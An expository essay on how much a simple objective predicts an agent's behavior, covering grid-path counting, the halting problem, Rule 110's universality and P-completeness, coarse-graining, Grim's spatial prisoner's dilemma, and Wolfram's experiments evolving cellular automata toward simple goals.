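# How Much Simple Objectives Tell Us About the Behavior of the Agents Optimizing Them

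## What it means to predict an agent from its objective

Predicting an agent from its objective means working out what a system will do from a description of what it is trying to achieve. Economists do this when they assume a firm maximizes profit and ask how it will respond to a tax. AI researchers do it when they ask how a program they trained to win a game will play. The method saves a lot of work when it succeeds, because an objective is often short, while the system pursuing it may be enormous or closed to inspection. Short objectives determine more of an agent's behavior in some cases than in others, and even in a toy problem they can leave much of it undetermined.

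Take a grid of 11 by 11 cells. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner, can step up, down, left or right to a neighboring cell, and must reach the top-right corner in as few moves as possible. It has to gain ten columns and ten rows, so the shortest trip takes 20 moves, ten to the right and ten up, in any order. Counting the orders means counting the ways to choose which ten of the 20 moves go right:

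$$\binom{20}{10} = \frac{20!}{10!\,10!} = 184{,}756.$$

An observer who knows only the objective can predict where a competent agent will finish and how long it will take, but not whether it will start by moving right or up.

Adding conditions to the objective reduces the number of possible paths. If the agent must also make as few turns as possible, only two paths remain (all the way right and then up, or all the way up and then right). If it must also start by going right, only one remains, and by then the objective is close to a set of directions.

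### Agents, objectives and rules

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment that tend to bring about some outcomes over others. This loose definition includes thermostats as well as chess programs. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) sets a stricter test: an agent would adapt its behavior if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat alone fails this test because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had converted to cool the room. A thermostat considered together with its designers passes, since they would have built it differently had they known about the conversion. For the same reason, the paper counts the process that trains an AI system as an agent, but generally not the trained system once its training has ended.

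An objective is a function or test that scores outcomes and so fixes what counts as success. A simple objective is one with a short description, such as "win the game" or "run as long as possible before stopping". A policy is the full rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into its next action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards, the usual objective is to find a policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this total, for an agent that starts in state $s_0$, as

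$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. If each move on the grid costs one point, the best possible total is −20. Many policies reach it. At 100 of the 121 cells, right and up are equally good, so there are $2^{100}$ policies (about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$) that take a shortest path from wherever the agent happens to stand. Any optimal policy must attain the same optimal value, as the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* put it, so the value gives no help in telling these policies apart.

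Knowing the rule a system follows gives much more information about its behavior than knowing an agent's objective, which fixes only what counts as success. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once, each by the same fixed rule applied to its neighborhood. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Given a starting pattern, anyone can compute each later state without considering what the pattern is for. The rule fixes every step, although finding the state at step one billion may take a billion steps of work. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls processes that allow no real shortcut computationally irreducible.

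Predicting an agent's action from its objective also requires information about the environment and the agent's competence. Simon (1996) argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that these are often enough. An economist who knows only that a firm maximizes profit can often predict how it will change its prices when a government taxes its products, without knowing who sets the prices or how. A visitor to the Arctic can guess from the snow that many of the animals will be white, knowing almost no biology beyond the facts that the animals are often hostile to one another, find one another by sight and have adapted to their surroundings.

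An agent's beliefs are harder to leave out of the prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that picks one of two treatments to maximize the average outcome, which is 0 or 1 for each patient. The system has learned exactly how both treatments turn out in its training population. Its owners then consider using it on patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at the better of two levels. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that agree on everything observable in training. In one, the new patients do well 80% of the time on treatment 1 and 20% of the time on treatment 0. In the other, they do well 40% of the time on treatment 1 and 80% of the time on treatment 0. Two systems with the same objective but different models would therefore look identical to an observer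 in training and choose opposite treatments for the new patients.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one action under every model that fits the data, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. They prove an exact condition for each, which an observer can in principle check from behavior alone. The medical system meets neither condition. These results assume that the agent is competent in its training environment and chooses optimally by its own model, so they describe a favorable case for prediction.

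They also assume that the observer knows what the agent is maximizing. Someone who has to infer the objective from behavior has less information. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, note that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and that an objective which scores every outcome zero is consistent with any behavior. They conclude that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing, among other things, where the system ends and its environment begins, and which goals count as meaningful. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly treats goal-directedness as a matter of how well a formal model fits a system. The difficulty is smaller where people wrote the objective down in advance, as the rules of a contest or the reward in a training run, though an agent may still end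 up pursuing something else.

### Four grades of prediction

Four grades of prediction, which differ in what the observer commits to, cover most of what people want to know about an agent. The grid objective is a good basis for some of them and a poor one for others.

| Grade | What the prediction states | What the grid objective yields |
|---|---|---|
| Exact next action | The move the agent makes now | One move at the 20 cells along the top and right edges; a choice of two at 100 others |
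| Final outcome | How the run ends | The far corner, after 20 moves |
| Property of every run | Something true of all runs without exception | The agent never moves left or down, and after ten moves it stands on the diagonal between the other two corners |
| Frequency | How often something happens | Nothing, until the observer knows how the agent breaks ties |

The last row matters more than it may seem, because agents that all satisfy the objective perfectly can differ widely in how often they pass through the center cell. An agent that picks one of the 184,756 paths uniformly at random passes through it about 34% of the time. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every cell where it has a choice does so about 25% of the time. An agent that always goes right until it reaches the edge never does.

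An agent's exact action can be easier to predict than the outcome. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the rest of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. A mouse that knows these odds and wants the cheese will go right, so the objective determines its action but not whether it finds the cheese, the reverse of the grid example.

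The grades also require different evidence. Running a system many times can estimate how often a behavior occurs, with a stated level of confidence. Showing that something holds in every run requires a proof or a check of every case, because an exception that occurs once in a million runs may not appear in the first thousand.

### Reaching a target from many starting points

We can also predict where many physical systems will end up without predicting their path, even when nobody would call those systems agents. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it along the way. A ball rolling in a valley is an optimizing system because it still comes to rest at the bottom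 if someone pushes it. Billiard balls in motion are not, since moving one changes where they all stop. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge puts it in. A tree is an optimizing system because it keeps growing toward full size after losing a branch, although its final shape will differ.

Flint also applies the definition to a short program that computes the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If a user overwrites the current guess mid-run, say from 1.3 to 5, the program still arrives at 1.41421. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer if its data were changed this way. But the basin excludes negative guesses, from which the same code settles on −1.41421.

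The essay *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines part of this idea precisely for patterns in Life. Let $C$ be a set of possible surroundings for a pattern $p$, and let $P$ be a set of target boards. The pattern is robust for $P$ within $C$ if, for every choice of surroundings in $C$, the run that starts with $p$ in those surroundings eventually reaches a board in $P$. One example is the eater, a small pattern that can absorb a glider (a five-cell pattern that travels across the board) and then recover its shape. If a board contains only an eater and gliders heading toward it, eventually only the eater remains. A block, four live cells in a square, stays unchanged if left alone but cannot recover this way.

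The definition picks out something interesting only when the target set $P$ is small and the set of starting boards $C$ is large, because any pattern is robust for a target set that already includes its starting boards. The essay leaves open how best to measure either size. Calling something an optimizing system therefore means predicting a final outcome for a whole range of starting points. If the range is infinite, nobody can check the prediction by running every case, so it needs a general argument. No mechanical method can always supply one, and the standard proof of this concerns a very simple kind of computer.

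### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, consists of an endless tape of squares that each hold one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. At each step the machine is in one of a fixed number of states. Its state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next, according to the table. In modern versions, an instruction can also halt the machine. The table is a fully known rule for the machine's behavior. Despite this simple design, a suitable Turing machine can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can.

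The halting problem asks whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Running the program will reveal a yes eventually, but it will never reveal a no, because a program that has not stopped after a billion steps might stop at the next one. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof that no general method exists:

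1. Suppose that someone has a program $H$ that correctly answers, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input.
2. Use $H$ to build another program, $q$. Given the text of any program $p$, $q$ asks $H$ whether $p$ would halt with its own text as input. If the answer is yes, $q$ enters an endless loop. If the answer is no, $q$ halts at once.
3. Now run $q$ on its own text. If it halts, $H$ must have answered that it would not. If it runs forever, $H$ must have answered that it would halt. Either way $H$ was wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

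In 1936, Turing proved that problems closely related to the halting problem have no general solution. Textbooks usually credit his paper with the halting result itself, but Hamkins and Nenu find neither the halting problem nor the familiar argument there, and Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published that argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

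A yes-or-no question about infinitely many inputs is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for all of them. Whether a program halts is undecidable, and Rice's theorem extends this result to a very wide class of questions about what programs compute. Many individual cases of an undecidable question are still easy to answer. *The Halting Problem*, a chapter of university lecture notes, gives the example of a machine that adds two numbers, which halts on every pair. A time limit also makes the question easier to answer, because running a program for five steps shows whether it halts within five steps.

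Even the program $q$ causes trouble only for the particular checker $H$ inside it, and a different checker might handle $q$ correctly while failing on some other program. For one fixed program and input, some algorithm trivially gives the right answer, because either the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct. But we may have no way of knowing which. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches through larger and larger numbers and prints a digit whenever it finds another pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13). The program is a few lines long and every step is easy to follow. It prints forever if there are infinitely many twin primes and eventually stops printing if there are not, so predicting whether it prints forever means settling a famous question in number theory.

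## Rule 110: a known rule whose long-run behavior is undecidable

The twin-prime program is hard to predict because its behavior depends on a difficult question about numbers. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton whose definition involves no such question. Anyone can learn the rule in a minute and work out what each cell will do next, but no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behavior.

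Rule 110 is one of the elementary cellular automata, which consist of a single row of cells with the values 0 and 1. A cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations of values. A rule assigns a new value to each combination, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Wolfram numbered them by writing the eight new values in a fixed order and reading the result as a binary number. For Rule 110 the new values are 01101110, which is binary for 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110:

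| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives the same rule in words. A 0 becomes a 1 if its right neighbor is 1, a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbors are 1, and every other cell keeps its value. Starting from a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, the first four steps are:

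```
step 0       1
step 1      11
step 2     111
step 3    1101
step 4   11111
```

At step 3 the middle cell of 111 becomes 0 because it has a 1 on each side. At step 4 it returns to 1 because the cell to its right is 1. The next two rows are 110001 and 1110011.

Some facts about every such run follow directly from the table. The rightmost 1 never changes, because the cell to its right is always 0. The cell just left of the leftmost 1 always becomes a 1. A finite pattern in an empty row therefore grows by exactly one cell per step, always on the left, so a single 1 becomes a pattern 1,000,001 cells wide after a million steps. The pattern's contents are much harder to predict than its width.

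### How Rule 110 can run any program

Knowing all eight entries of Rule 110's table did not make it obvious what the rule could do. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that the rule is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. According to Wolfram Science, the website of Wolfram's book on the subject, Wolfram asked a young assistant, Matthew Cook, to work out the details of a proof. After a few months Cook became increasingly convinced that nobody would ever find one, but he had the main elements by 1994. He published the full proof in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

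Cook's construction uses a background pattern 14 cells wide, 00010011011111, which repeats along the row and recurs every seven steps. Smaller patterns move across this background at constant speed or stay in place. One kind moves two cells to the right every three steps, another moves eight cells to the left every thirty steps, and a third is stationary. When two of them meet, they may pass through each other or turn into other patterns, depending on their kinds and spacing. Cook arranged long sequences of these patterns so that they act as signals and their collisions carry out a computation.

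The computation is that of a cyclic tag system, a simple machine with a working string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of strings that it cycles through in order. At each step, the machine removes the first letter of the working string. If that letter was a Y, it adds the current list entry to the end of the working string; otherwise it adds nothing. Then it moves on to the next entry.

In Rule 110, a group of patterns in the middle of the row represents the working string. The list arrives from the right as an endlessly repeating sequence of patterns. When a list entry reaches the first letter of the working string, the collision destroys that letter. A destroyed Y leaves a pattern that lets the entry through, while a destroyed N leaves one that blocks it. Other patterns arrive at regular intervals from the left and turn the entries that get through into new letters at the far end of the working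 string.

Cyclic tag systems may look too limited to do much, but they can imitate richer systems by spelling out a larger alphabet in Ys and Ns. Cook mentions a system by Liesbeth De Mol for the 3x + 1 problem, a puzzle about what happens when one repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces each odd number x with 3x + 1. Written with the letters a, b and c, De Mol's system has three replacement rules: a gives bc, b gives a, and c gives aaa. At each step it deletes the first two letters and adds the replacement for the first of them to the end. A row of three a's represents the number 3 and develops like this:

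aaa → abc → cbc → caaa → aaaaa

The five a's at the end represent 5, the result of tripling 3, adding 1 and halving.

To turn this into a cyclic tag system, we write a as YNN, b as NYN and c as NNY. The list has six entries: the three replacements in this code, followed by three empty strings. If the working string is YNNYNNYNN (aaa), the first letter is Y, so the machine appends the first entry, NYNNNY (bc). The next two letters are Ns and add nothing, and the three after that add nothing because their entries are empty. After six steps, the string is YNNNYNNNY, the code for abc.

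Cook (2009) sets out a complete procedure for translating any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row for Rule 110. The row has a finite central section, with one pattern repeating forever to its left and another to its right. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the Turing machine halts.

Whether the sequence ever appears is therefore undecidable. If an algorithm could answer this question correctly for every such starting row, we could solve the halting problem by translating any program into a row and running the algorithm on it. It is also undecidable whether some cell ever goes through the values 1101010101111111 in successive steps, because this happens if and only if the machine halts.

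The proof covers starting rows with the two repeating patterns, but not rows that contain only 0s outside a finite section, such as a row with a single 1. Many individual rows are also easy to predict. For example, a row of all 0s stays that way forever.

### Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility

Wolfram argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) that many physical systems are computationally irreducible, so in general the only way to find out what they will do is to simulate or observe them. The Wolfram Physics Project's *Multicomputational Irreducibility* (2022) describes computational irreducibility as a key concept that distinguished Wolfram's 1980s papers from other theoretical work on computability.

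Rule 90 is an automaton that does have a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1, and 0 otherwise. Over two steps, the effects of the cells in between cancel out, so the same rule applies to the two cells at distance two. It also applies over four steps at distance four, over eight steps at distance eight, and so on for every power of two. An observer can therefore find a cell's value after 1,024 steps by looking at only two cells of the starting row. Without the shortcut, updating every cell that could affect the answer, from 1,024 cells at the first step down to one at the last, would take $1{,}024 \times 1{,}025 / 2 = 524{,}800$ updates.

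In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram uses a different automaton to show what happens when no shortcut is available. One small starting pattern dies out, but this becomes clear only after 1,017 steps. Two others are still going after ten million steps, at widths of 339,028 and 390,023 cells, and Wolfram could not say how they would end. He reasons that guaranteeing an answer in general would require compressing infinitely many steps into a finite calculation. If the system is irreducible, this is impossible, and its ultimate behavior is undecidable.

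Wolfram suspects, but does not prove, that this automaton is irreducible. The argument also has to exclude easy questions. For example, a finite Rule 110 pattern in an empty row will never die out, because its rightmost 1 never changes. We can know this even if the only way to find the pattern's contents is to run it. Wolfram allows for such questions in his broader conjecture, which is that *almost* any nontrivial question about the ultimate behavior of a complex-looking system is undecidable.

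### The proved limit on shortcuts

Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved the precise result closest to Wolfram's idea. It concerns predicting Rule 110 for a given number of steps, $t$, which is always possible by simulation. A single processor can find one cell's value after $t$ steps with about $t^2$ updates. With enough processors to update all the relevant cells at once, this takes $t$ rounds.

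A large parallel speedup would reduce the number of rounds to some fixed power of $\log t$ without using an unreasonable number of processors. If that power were two, for example, a million steps would take about 400 rounds (ignoring constant factors). NC is the class of problems that allow such a speedup. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Here the input counts as at least $t$ symbols long, so simulating $t$ steps takes polynomial time.

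Neary and Woods showed that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and every other problem in P can be efficiently translated into it. A fast parallel method for Rule 110 would therefore provide one for every problem in P, and P would equal NC, the class of problems that have such methods. Researchers widely believe that the two classes differ, but no one has proved it, so the theorem rules out a large parallel speedup only under that assumption.

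Cook's original translation was too slow to prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. It represented the Turing machine's tape by the number of times a symbol repeats, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the tape. Neary and Woods found a way for the tag system to keep track of the order of the symbols, which reduced the slowdown to polynomial. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), they call Rule 110 the simplest one-dimensional, nearest-neighbor automaton whose prediction problem is known to be P-complete.

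The theorem does not rule out smaller savings. For example, an observer could prepare a table that gives a cell's value ten steps ahead for all $2^{21} = 2{,}097{,}152$ possible states of the 21 cells that can affect it. Each lookup would then cover ten steps. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, which studies automata that model fluids, treats as a separate question whether parallel computers could predict $t$ steps in a number of rounds proportional to $t^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1. Under a further unproved assumption, it shows that $\alpha$ must be at least 1/2 for those automata.

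Some descriptions of Rule 110 go beyond these results. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine learning paper, infers from the rule's universality that computing a cell's value requires simulating each step in sequence, "without shortcuts". Universality shows that some starting rows encode hard computations, but not that every row does, or that the hard ones can't be computed any faster than by simulating every step.

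### Predicting blocks of cells

Observers who do not need the value of every cell can sometimes predict much more. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), looked for ways to coarse-grain the elementary rules, which means finding a rule that describes their behavior at a larger scale. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and used a fixed table, $P$, to turn each block into a single new cell. The method succeeds if some rule $g$ predicts the new cells exactly. Running the original rule $f$ for $N$ steps and then applying $P$ must give the same result as applying $P$ first and running $g$ for one step:

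$$P(f^N(x)) = g(P(x)) \quad \text{for every row } x.$$

Rule 146, for instance, usually produces rows that look random. Suppose we group its cells into blocks of three and replace each block with one new cell, which is 1 if the block is 111 and 0 otherwise. Under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier, and therefore from nine 1s in a row three steps earlier. So if we update the new cells once every three steps, a new cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbors were 1 before, which is Rule 128. That rule is easy to predict, because every finite stretch of 1s loses a cell from each end at every step until it disappears.

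Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110. The 16 exceptions include Rule 30, another rule that produces random-looking rows. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search only small blocks, so larger blocks might work for some of the exceptions.

Coarse-graining makes prediction easier by discarding detail, and sometimes it discards everything of interest. In the example above, the observer can no longer tell seven of the eight blocks apart. One valid coarse-graining of Rule 110 uses blocks of five cells and turns 01010 into a 1 and every other block into a 0. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so it can appear only in the starting row, and the new cells are all 0 from the first step onward. This prediction is always correct, but it gives no information about whether a Turing machine encoded in the original cells will halt.

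The value of a coarse-grained prediction therefore depends on what the observer wants to know. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that computational irreducibility rules out prediction only by the strictest standards, so it does not make a process unpredictable in general. A related objection is that the term treats how hard a system is to predict as a yes-or-no property, when it is a matter of degree. For example, chemists and ecologists both rely on simplified models, but the chemists' models tend to work much better in new conditions. Calling both chemical and ecological systems irreducible would hide this difference.

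### Players who copy their best-scoring neighbor

The cells of Rule 110 have no goals, but Grim (1997) proved in *The Undecidability of the Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma* that the behavior of players seeking high scores can also be undecidable. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing.

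Grim studied a version in which every cell of a grid holds a player with a fixed strategy. Each player plays an endless series of rounds against each of its eight neighbors, and its score is the sum of its average scores in these games. It then switches to the strategy of its highest-scoring neighbor if that neighbor outscored it, breaking ties at random.

Grim describes two runs on a 64 by 64 grid whose opposite edges join up. Both began with the same eight strategies in the same proportions, but in different arrangements. In the first run, tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's previous move, had taken over the whole grid by generation 22. In the second, the grid stopped changing at generation 5. Most players then either always defected or cooperated once and defected from then on, with a few islands of other strategies among them. Knowing the strategies and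 their proportions was not enough to predict which would win.

The proof concerns whether a finite arrangement of players on an infinite grid will make one strategy spread without limit. Grim designed six strategies for it, four of which imitate an electric circuit: one for the background, one for wires, and two for the front and back of a pulse that travels along a wire. Every strategy opens with its own three-move code, which lets opponents recognize it and respond with a set sequence of moves. When a wire player meets a background player, for example, their moves soon start repeating every 106 rounds. In each cycle the wire player gets 262 points and the background player gets 92, or averages of 2.472 and 0.868 per round.

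These scores hold a wire in place. Two wire players average 2.412 each against one another, and two background players average 2.667. A player in the middle of a straight wire, with two wire neighbors and six background neighbors, therefore scores

$$2 \times 2.412 + 6 \times 2.472 = 19.66.$$

A background player beside the wire scores only 15.94, so the wire player keeps its strategy. The background player also keeps its strategy, because it has a neighbor farther from the wire that scores more than the wire player. That neighbor is surrounded by background players and scores 8 × 2.667 = 21.34.

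Grim tuned the other scores so that pulses move along wires and pass through junctions that act as logic gates. These parts, together with a memory loop in the background that can hold a message of any length, can imitate any Turing machine. The two remaining strategies form what Grim calls a strategy bomb, nine players with an aggressive strategy inside a protective border. A pulse along a particular wire releases the nine players, and their strategy spreads without limit.

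If the machine sends this pulse only when it halts, the aggressive strategy takes over if and only if the machine halts. So no algorithm can determine, for every finite arrangement of these players, whether one strategy will take over. This is true even if the observer knows the payoffs, every player's strategy and how players respond to their neighbors' success, and can compute each generation from the last. Grim adds that the same method can show that other questions are undecidable, such as whether tit for tat will ever die out.

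Grim had to engineer the strategies carefully, finding the scores through "simple but excruciating experimentation". The players only copy their neighbors, so the proof does not directly cover agents that choose their actions by working out the consequences. Grim notes that the result applies to an idealized, infinite model, and compares it to undecidability in arithmetic, which does not make ordinary arithmetic hopeless. On a finite grid with a fixed way of breaking ties, some arrangement must eventually recur, so running the game for long enough always answers the question. A 64 by 64 grid with eight strategies has about $10^{3699}$ possible arrangements, so this could take far too long to be useful, although both of Grim's example runs settled within 22 generations.

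## Cellular automata evolved to meet a simple goal

Grim designed his strategies by hand. Researchers can also choose a goal first and then search for a rule that meets it. Once the search finds one, they can check how much they could have inferred about it from the goal alone. Wolfram has published experiments of this kind since 2024, and Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield and Rajarshi Das ran earlier ones in the 1990s.

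Wolfram introduced his method in the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (2024), as a minimal model of evolution. It uses automata like Rule 110 but with three possible colors, one of which (white) counts as empty, so a rule is a table with $3^3 = 27$ entries. The search has five steps:

1. Start from the null rule, whose entries are all white, so that any pattern dies at once.
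2. Change one randomly chosen entry to another color.
3. Run the new rule from a single colored cell and score the result.
4. Keep the change if the score is at least as good as before. Otherwise undo it.
5. Return to step 2.

The first score was the pattern's lifetime, the number of steps before every cell turns white. Patterns that went on forever counted as failures. Separate runs reached lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723 steps, each with a different-looking pattern. Step 4 has to accept changes that leave the score the same, because many entries have no effect until other entries have changed. When Wolfram kept only strict improvements, the search could take only one step from the null rule.

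### Searching for an exact row of colors

The Wolfram Institute's *What's Special about Life?* (November 2025) applies the same search to four colors and a wider range of goals. With four colors the table has $4^3 = 64$ entries, so there are $4^{64}$ possible rules, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. One goal is a row of three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. The score is the number of cells that differ from this target. One run took about 4,000 mutations to match it perfectly. Its patterns were highly irregular early on, but the final one had an almost completely simple structure. Only a small fraction of runs reached a perfect match within 10,000 mutations.

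Most targets are impossible for any rule in the family. A pattern can grow by one cell on each side per step, so the row is 101 cells wide after 50 steps and could take $4^{101}$ forms, or about $6 \times 10^{60}$. Even if every rule produced a different row, the rules would produce only about one in $2 \times 10^{22}$ of the possible rows. The search can also fail to find a rule that produces the target when one exists. Wolfram mapped every possible mutation for a much smaller family, two-color rules run for three steps. These rules can produce 18 of the 128 possible seven-cell rows. For one of those 18, the search succeeded only about 25% of the time and otherwise got stuck on a different row.

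Wolfram calls the typical number of mutations needed to reach a goal its mutational complexity. He estimates it as the median over many runs, often allowing some errors in the final row. Rows with short descriptions tend to need fewer mutations, and longer target lifetimes need more. Mutational complexity roughly indicates how long a search will take, but not which rule the search will find. Estimating it also requires running the search many times.

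### Measuring how regular the evolved patterns are

Randomly chosen rules tend to produce patterns that are either very simple or irregular almost throughout. According to *What's Special about Life?*, rules evolved for a goal typically do something in between, which Wolfram calls mechanoidal behavior. Their patterns contain repeated motifs and parts that work somewhat independently, with patches of irregular behavior among them. He argues that this happens largely regardless of which simple goal the rules evolved to meet. If so, knowing only that a rule evolved for some simple goal is enough to predict something about its patterns.

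Wolfram measures the regularity of a pattern by compressing its picture with a standard function and counting the bytes. In searches for a target row, the compressed size starts small, because the null rule leaves the picture almost blank. It then rises to a peak and falls, even though the average number of errors declines throughout. The final patterns compress much better than those of nearly all random rules, apart from the very simple ones.

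A general-purpose compressor is a weak test of whether a pattern is predictable, because it detects only the kinds of regularity its designers built it to find. A four-color rule has 64 entries of two bits each, so 16 bytes and a step count are enough to regenerate any of these pictures, even one that compresses badly. A large compressed file therefore does not show that the pattern is computationally irreducible. Wolfram acknowledges that no compression method is best for everything, and reports that two other common methods gave essentially the same results. However, he mostly identifies mechanoidal behavior by eye, from pictures of individual runs.

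The choice of targets may also explain some of the regularity. When Wolfram used the output of randomly chosen rules as targets, the search easily matched the simple targets but still had many errors on the complicated ones after 10,000 mutations. The perfect matches are therefore mostly to regular rows, which makes it less surprising that the patterns leading to them are regular too.

### Strict goals and loose goals

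Another goal in *What's Special about Life?* is for the four colors to be equally common in the row at step 50, in any arrangement. The search fairly quickly finds rules that meet this goal in very different ways. One rule produces a simple pattern with equal numbers of each color at every step. Others produce complicated patterns that happen to have equal numbers at step 50 but not just before or after. All of these solutions are fragile, because changing a single cell typically starts a disturbance that spreads and ruins the balance.

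Wolfram then made the goal stricter. At each step of the search, he also ran the rule with a few cells altered, and he kept a mutation only if neither the normal run nor any altered run scored worse than before. Rules that met the goal exactly under this test commonly produced simple patterns. When he allowed even slightly unequal colors, complicated behavior soon returned. In a related experiment, he required a certain share of the cells in the whole pattern to be red. As he raised that share, the search took longer and the patterns became more regular.

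A lifetime of exactly 50 steps is a looser goal, since it specifies when the pattern must end but almost nothing about what it looks like before then. With three colors, the search usually gets stuck at lifetimes close to 50, while with four it usually succeeds. A few of the successful rules have a visible mechanism, but most, as Wolfram puts it, "just work" for no obvious reason.

None of these goals specifies what should happen after the scored run ends. Wolfram evolved some rules to produce triangles whose sides spread at a given rate, and many drifted from that rate when he ran them for longer. For rates above about 0.74 cells per step, the search tended to find rules that added a "hat" at the top of the pattern, where growth begins, instead of producing a side with a steady slope. These rules scored well because the score did not distinguish between the two shapes. Someone who knew the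 intended goal but had not seen the patterns would have predicted a triangle.

### Do simple goals lead to complicated behavior?

In *Games between Programs* (June 2026), Wolfram seems to summarize this research in the opposite way, writing that adaptive evolution tends to make even a simple, fixed objective "be achieved in a complicated way". The three-block rule does not fit that description because its structure is almost completely simple.

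The statement fits the experiments on lifetime much better. In the Wolfram Institute's *Foundations of Biological Evolution* (December 2024), Wolfram tries to explain why two long-lived patterns last. One of them contains a "blade", a region whose left edge moves one cell every seven steps and whose right edge moves four cells every twelve. The edges converge, so a blade of any width eventually vanishes, after a time roughly proportional to its width. This is a shortcut, but it does not explain why the rule forms a blade from a single red cell. Wolfram found no useful shortcut for the other pattern. When he rewarded width instead of lifetime, the patterns were wider but otherwise looked remarkably similar, so it was hard to tell from their general appearance which goal had produced them.

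In at least one family of rules, the complexity does not depend on the search method. In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, Wolfram tested all of the roughly two billion two-color rules in which a cell's new value depends on five cells. About 75 million produce patterns that die out, and the longest lasts 308 steps. Every one of these patterns that lasts more than 100 steps is elaborate, so any method that finds one will find an elaborate pattern. But this does not hold for every kind of program. Turing machines that Wolfram evolved to run for a long time before halting tended to behave more regularly than the long-lived automata.

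The two summaries are compatible if we distinguish how short a goal is from how much it rules out. "Last exactly 50 steps" and "end in three equal blocks" are about equally short, but the second goal fixes the color of every cell in a row. Wolfram's experiments suggest that irregular behavior persists when the goal allows it or when the search stops early. We can't tell whether the solution will be regular just from how short the goal is.

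Lifetimes also depend on the search method, so knowing only that a search favors long lifetimes is not enough to predict how long they will get. Houghton (2025), in *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution*, repeated the lifetime experiment with populations of 100 three-color rules. With mutation alone, the best rule in a typical run reached a lifetime of 40. Houghton then put the rules in groups of four and repeatedly replaced the worst group with offspring of the best one. Scoring each group by the sum of its members' lifetimes gave a typical best of 48.5. Scoring it by the lifetime of its best member raised this to 149, apparently because weaker rules survived alongside strong ones and kept the population varied.

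### Tournaments between small programs

In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram replaced the fixed goals with contests. The players are finite state machines, programs with a few internal states. Each state specifies one of two actions, and the opponent's last action determines which state comes next. There are 22 behaviorally distinct machines with two states and 956 with three. Wolfram played all the machines of each size against one another and ranked them by average payoff. He began with matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ.

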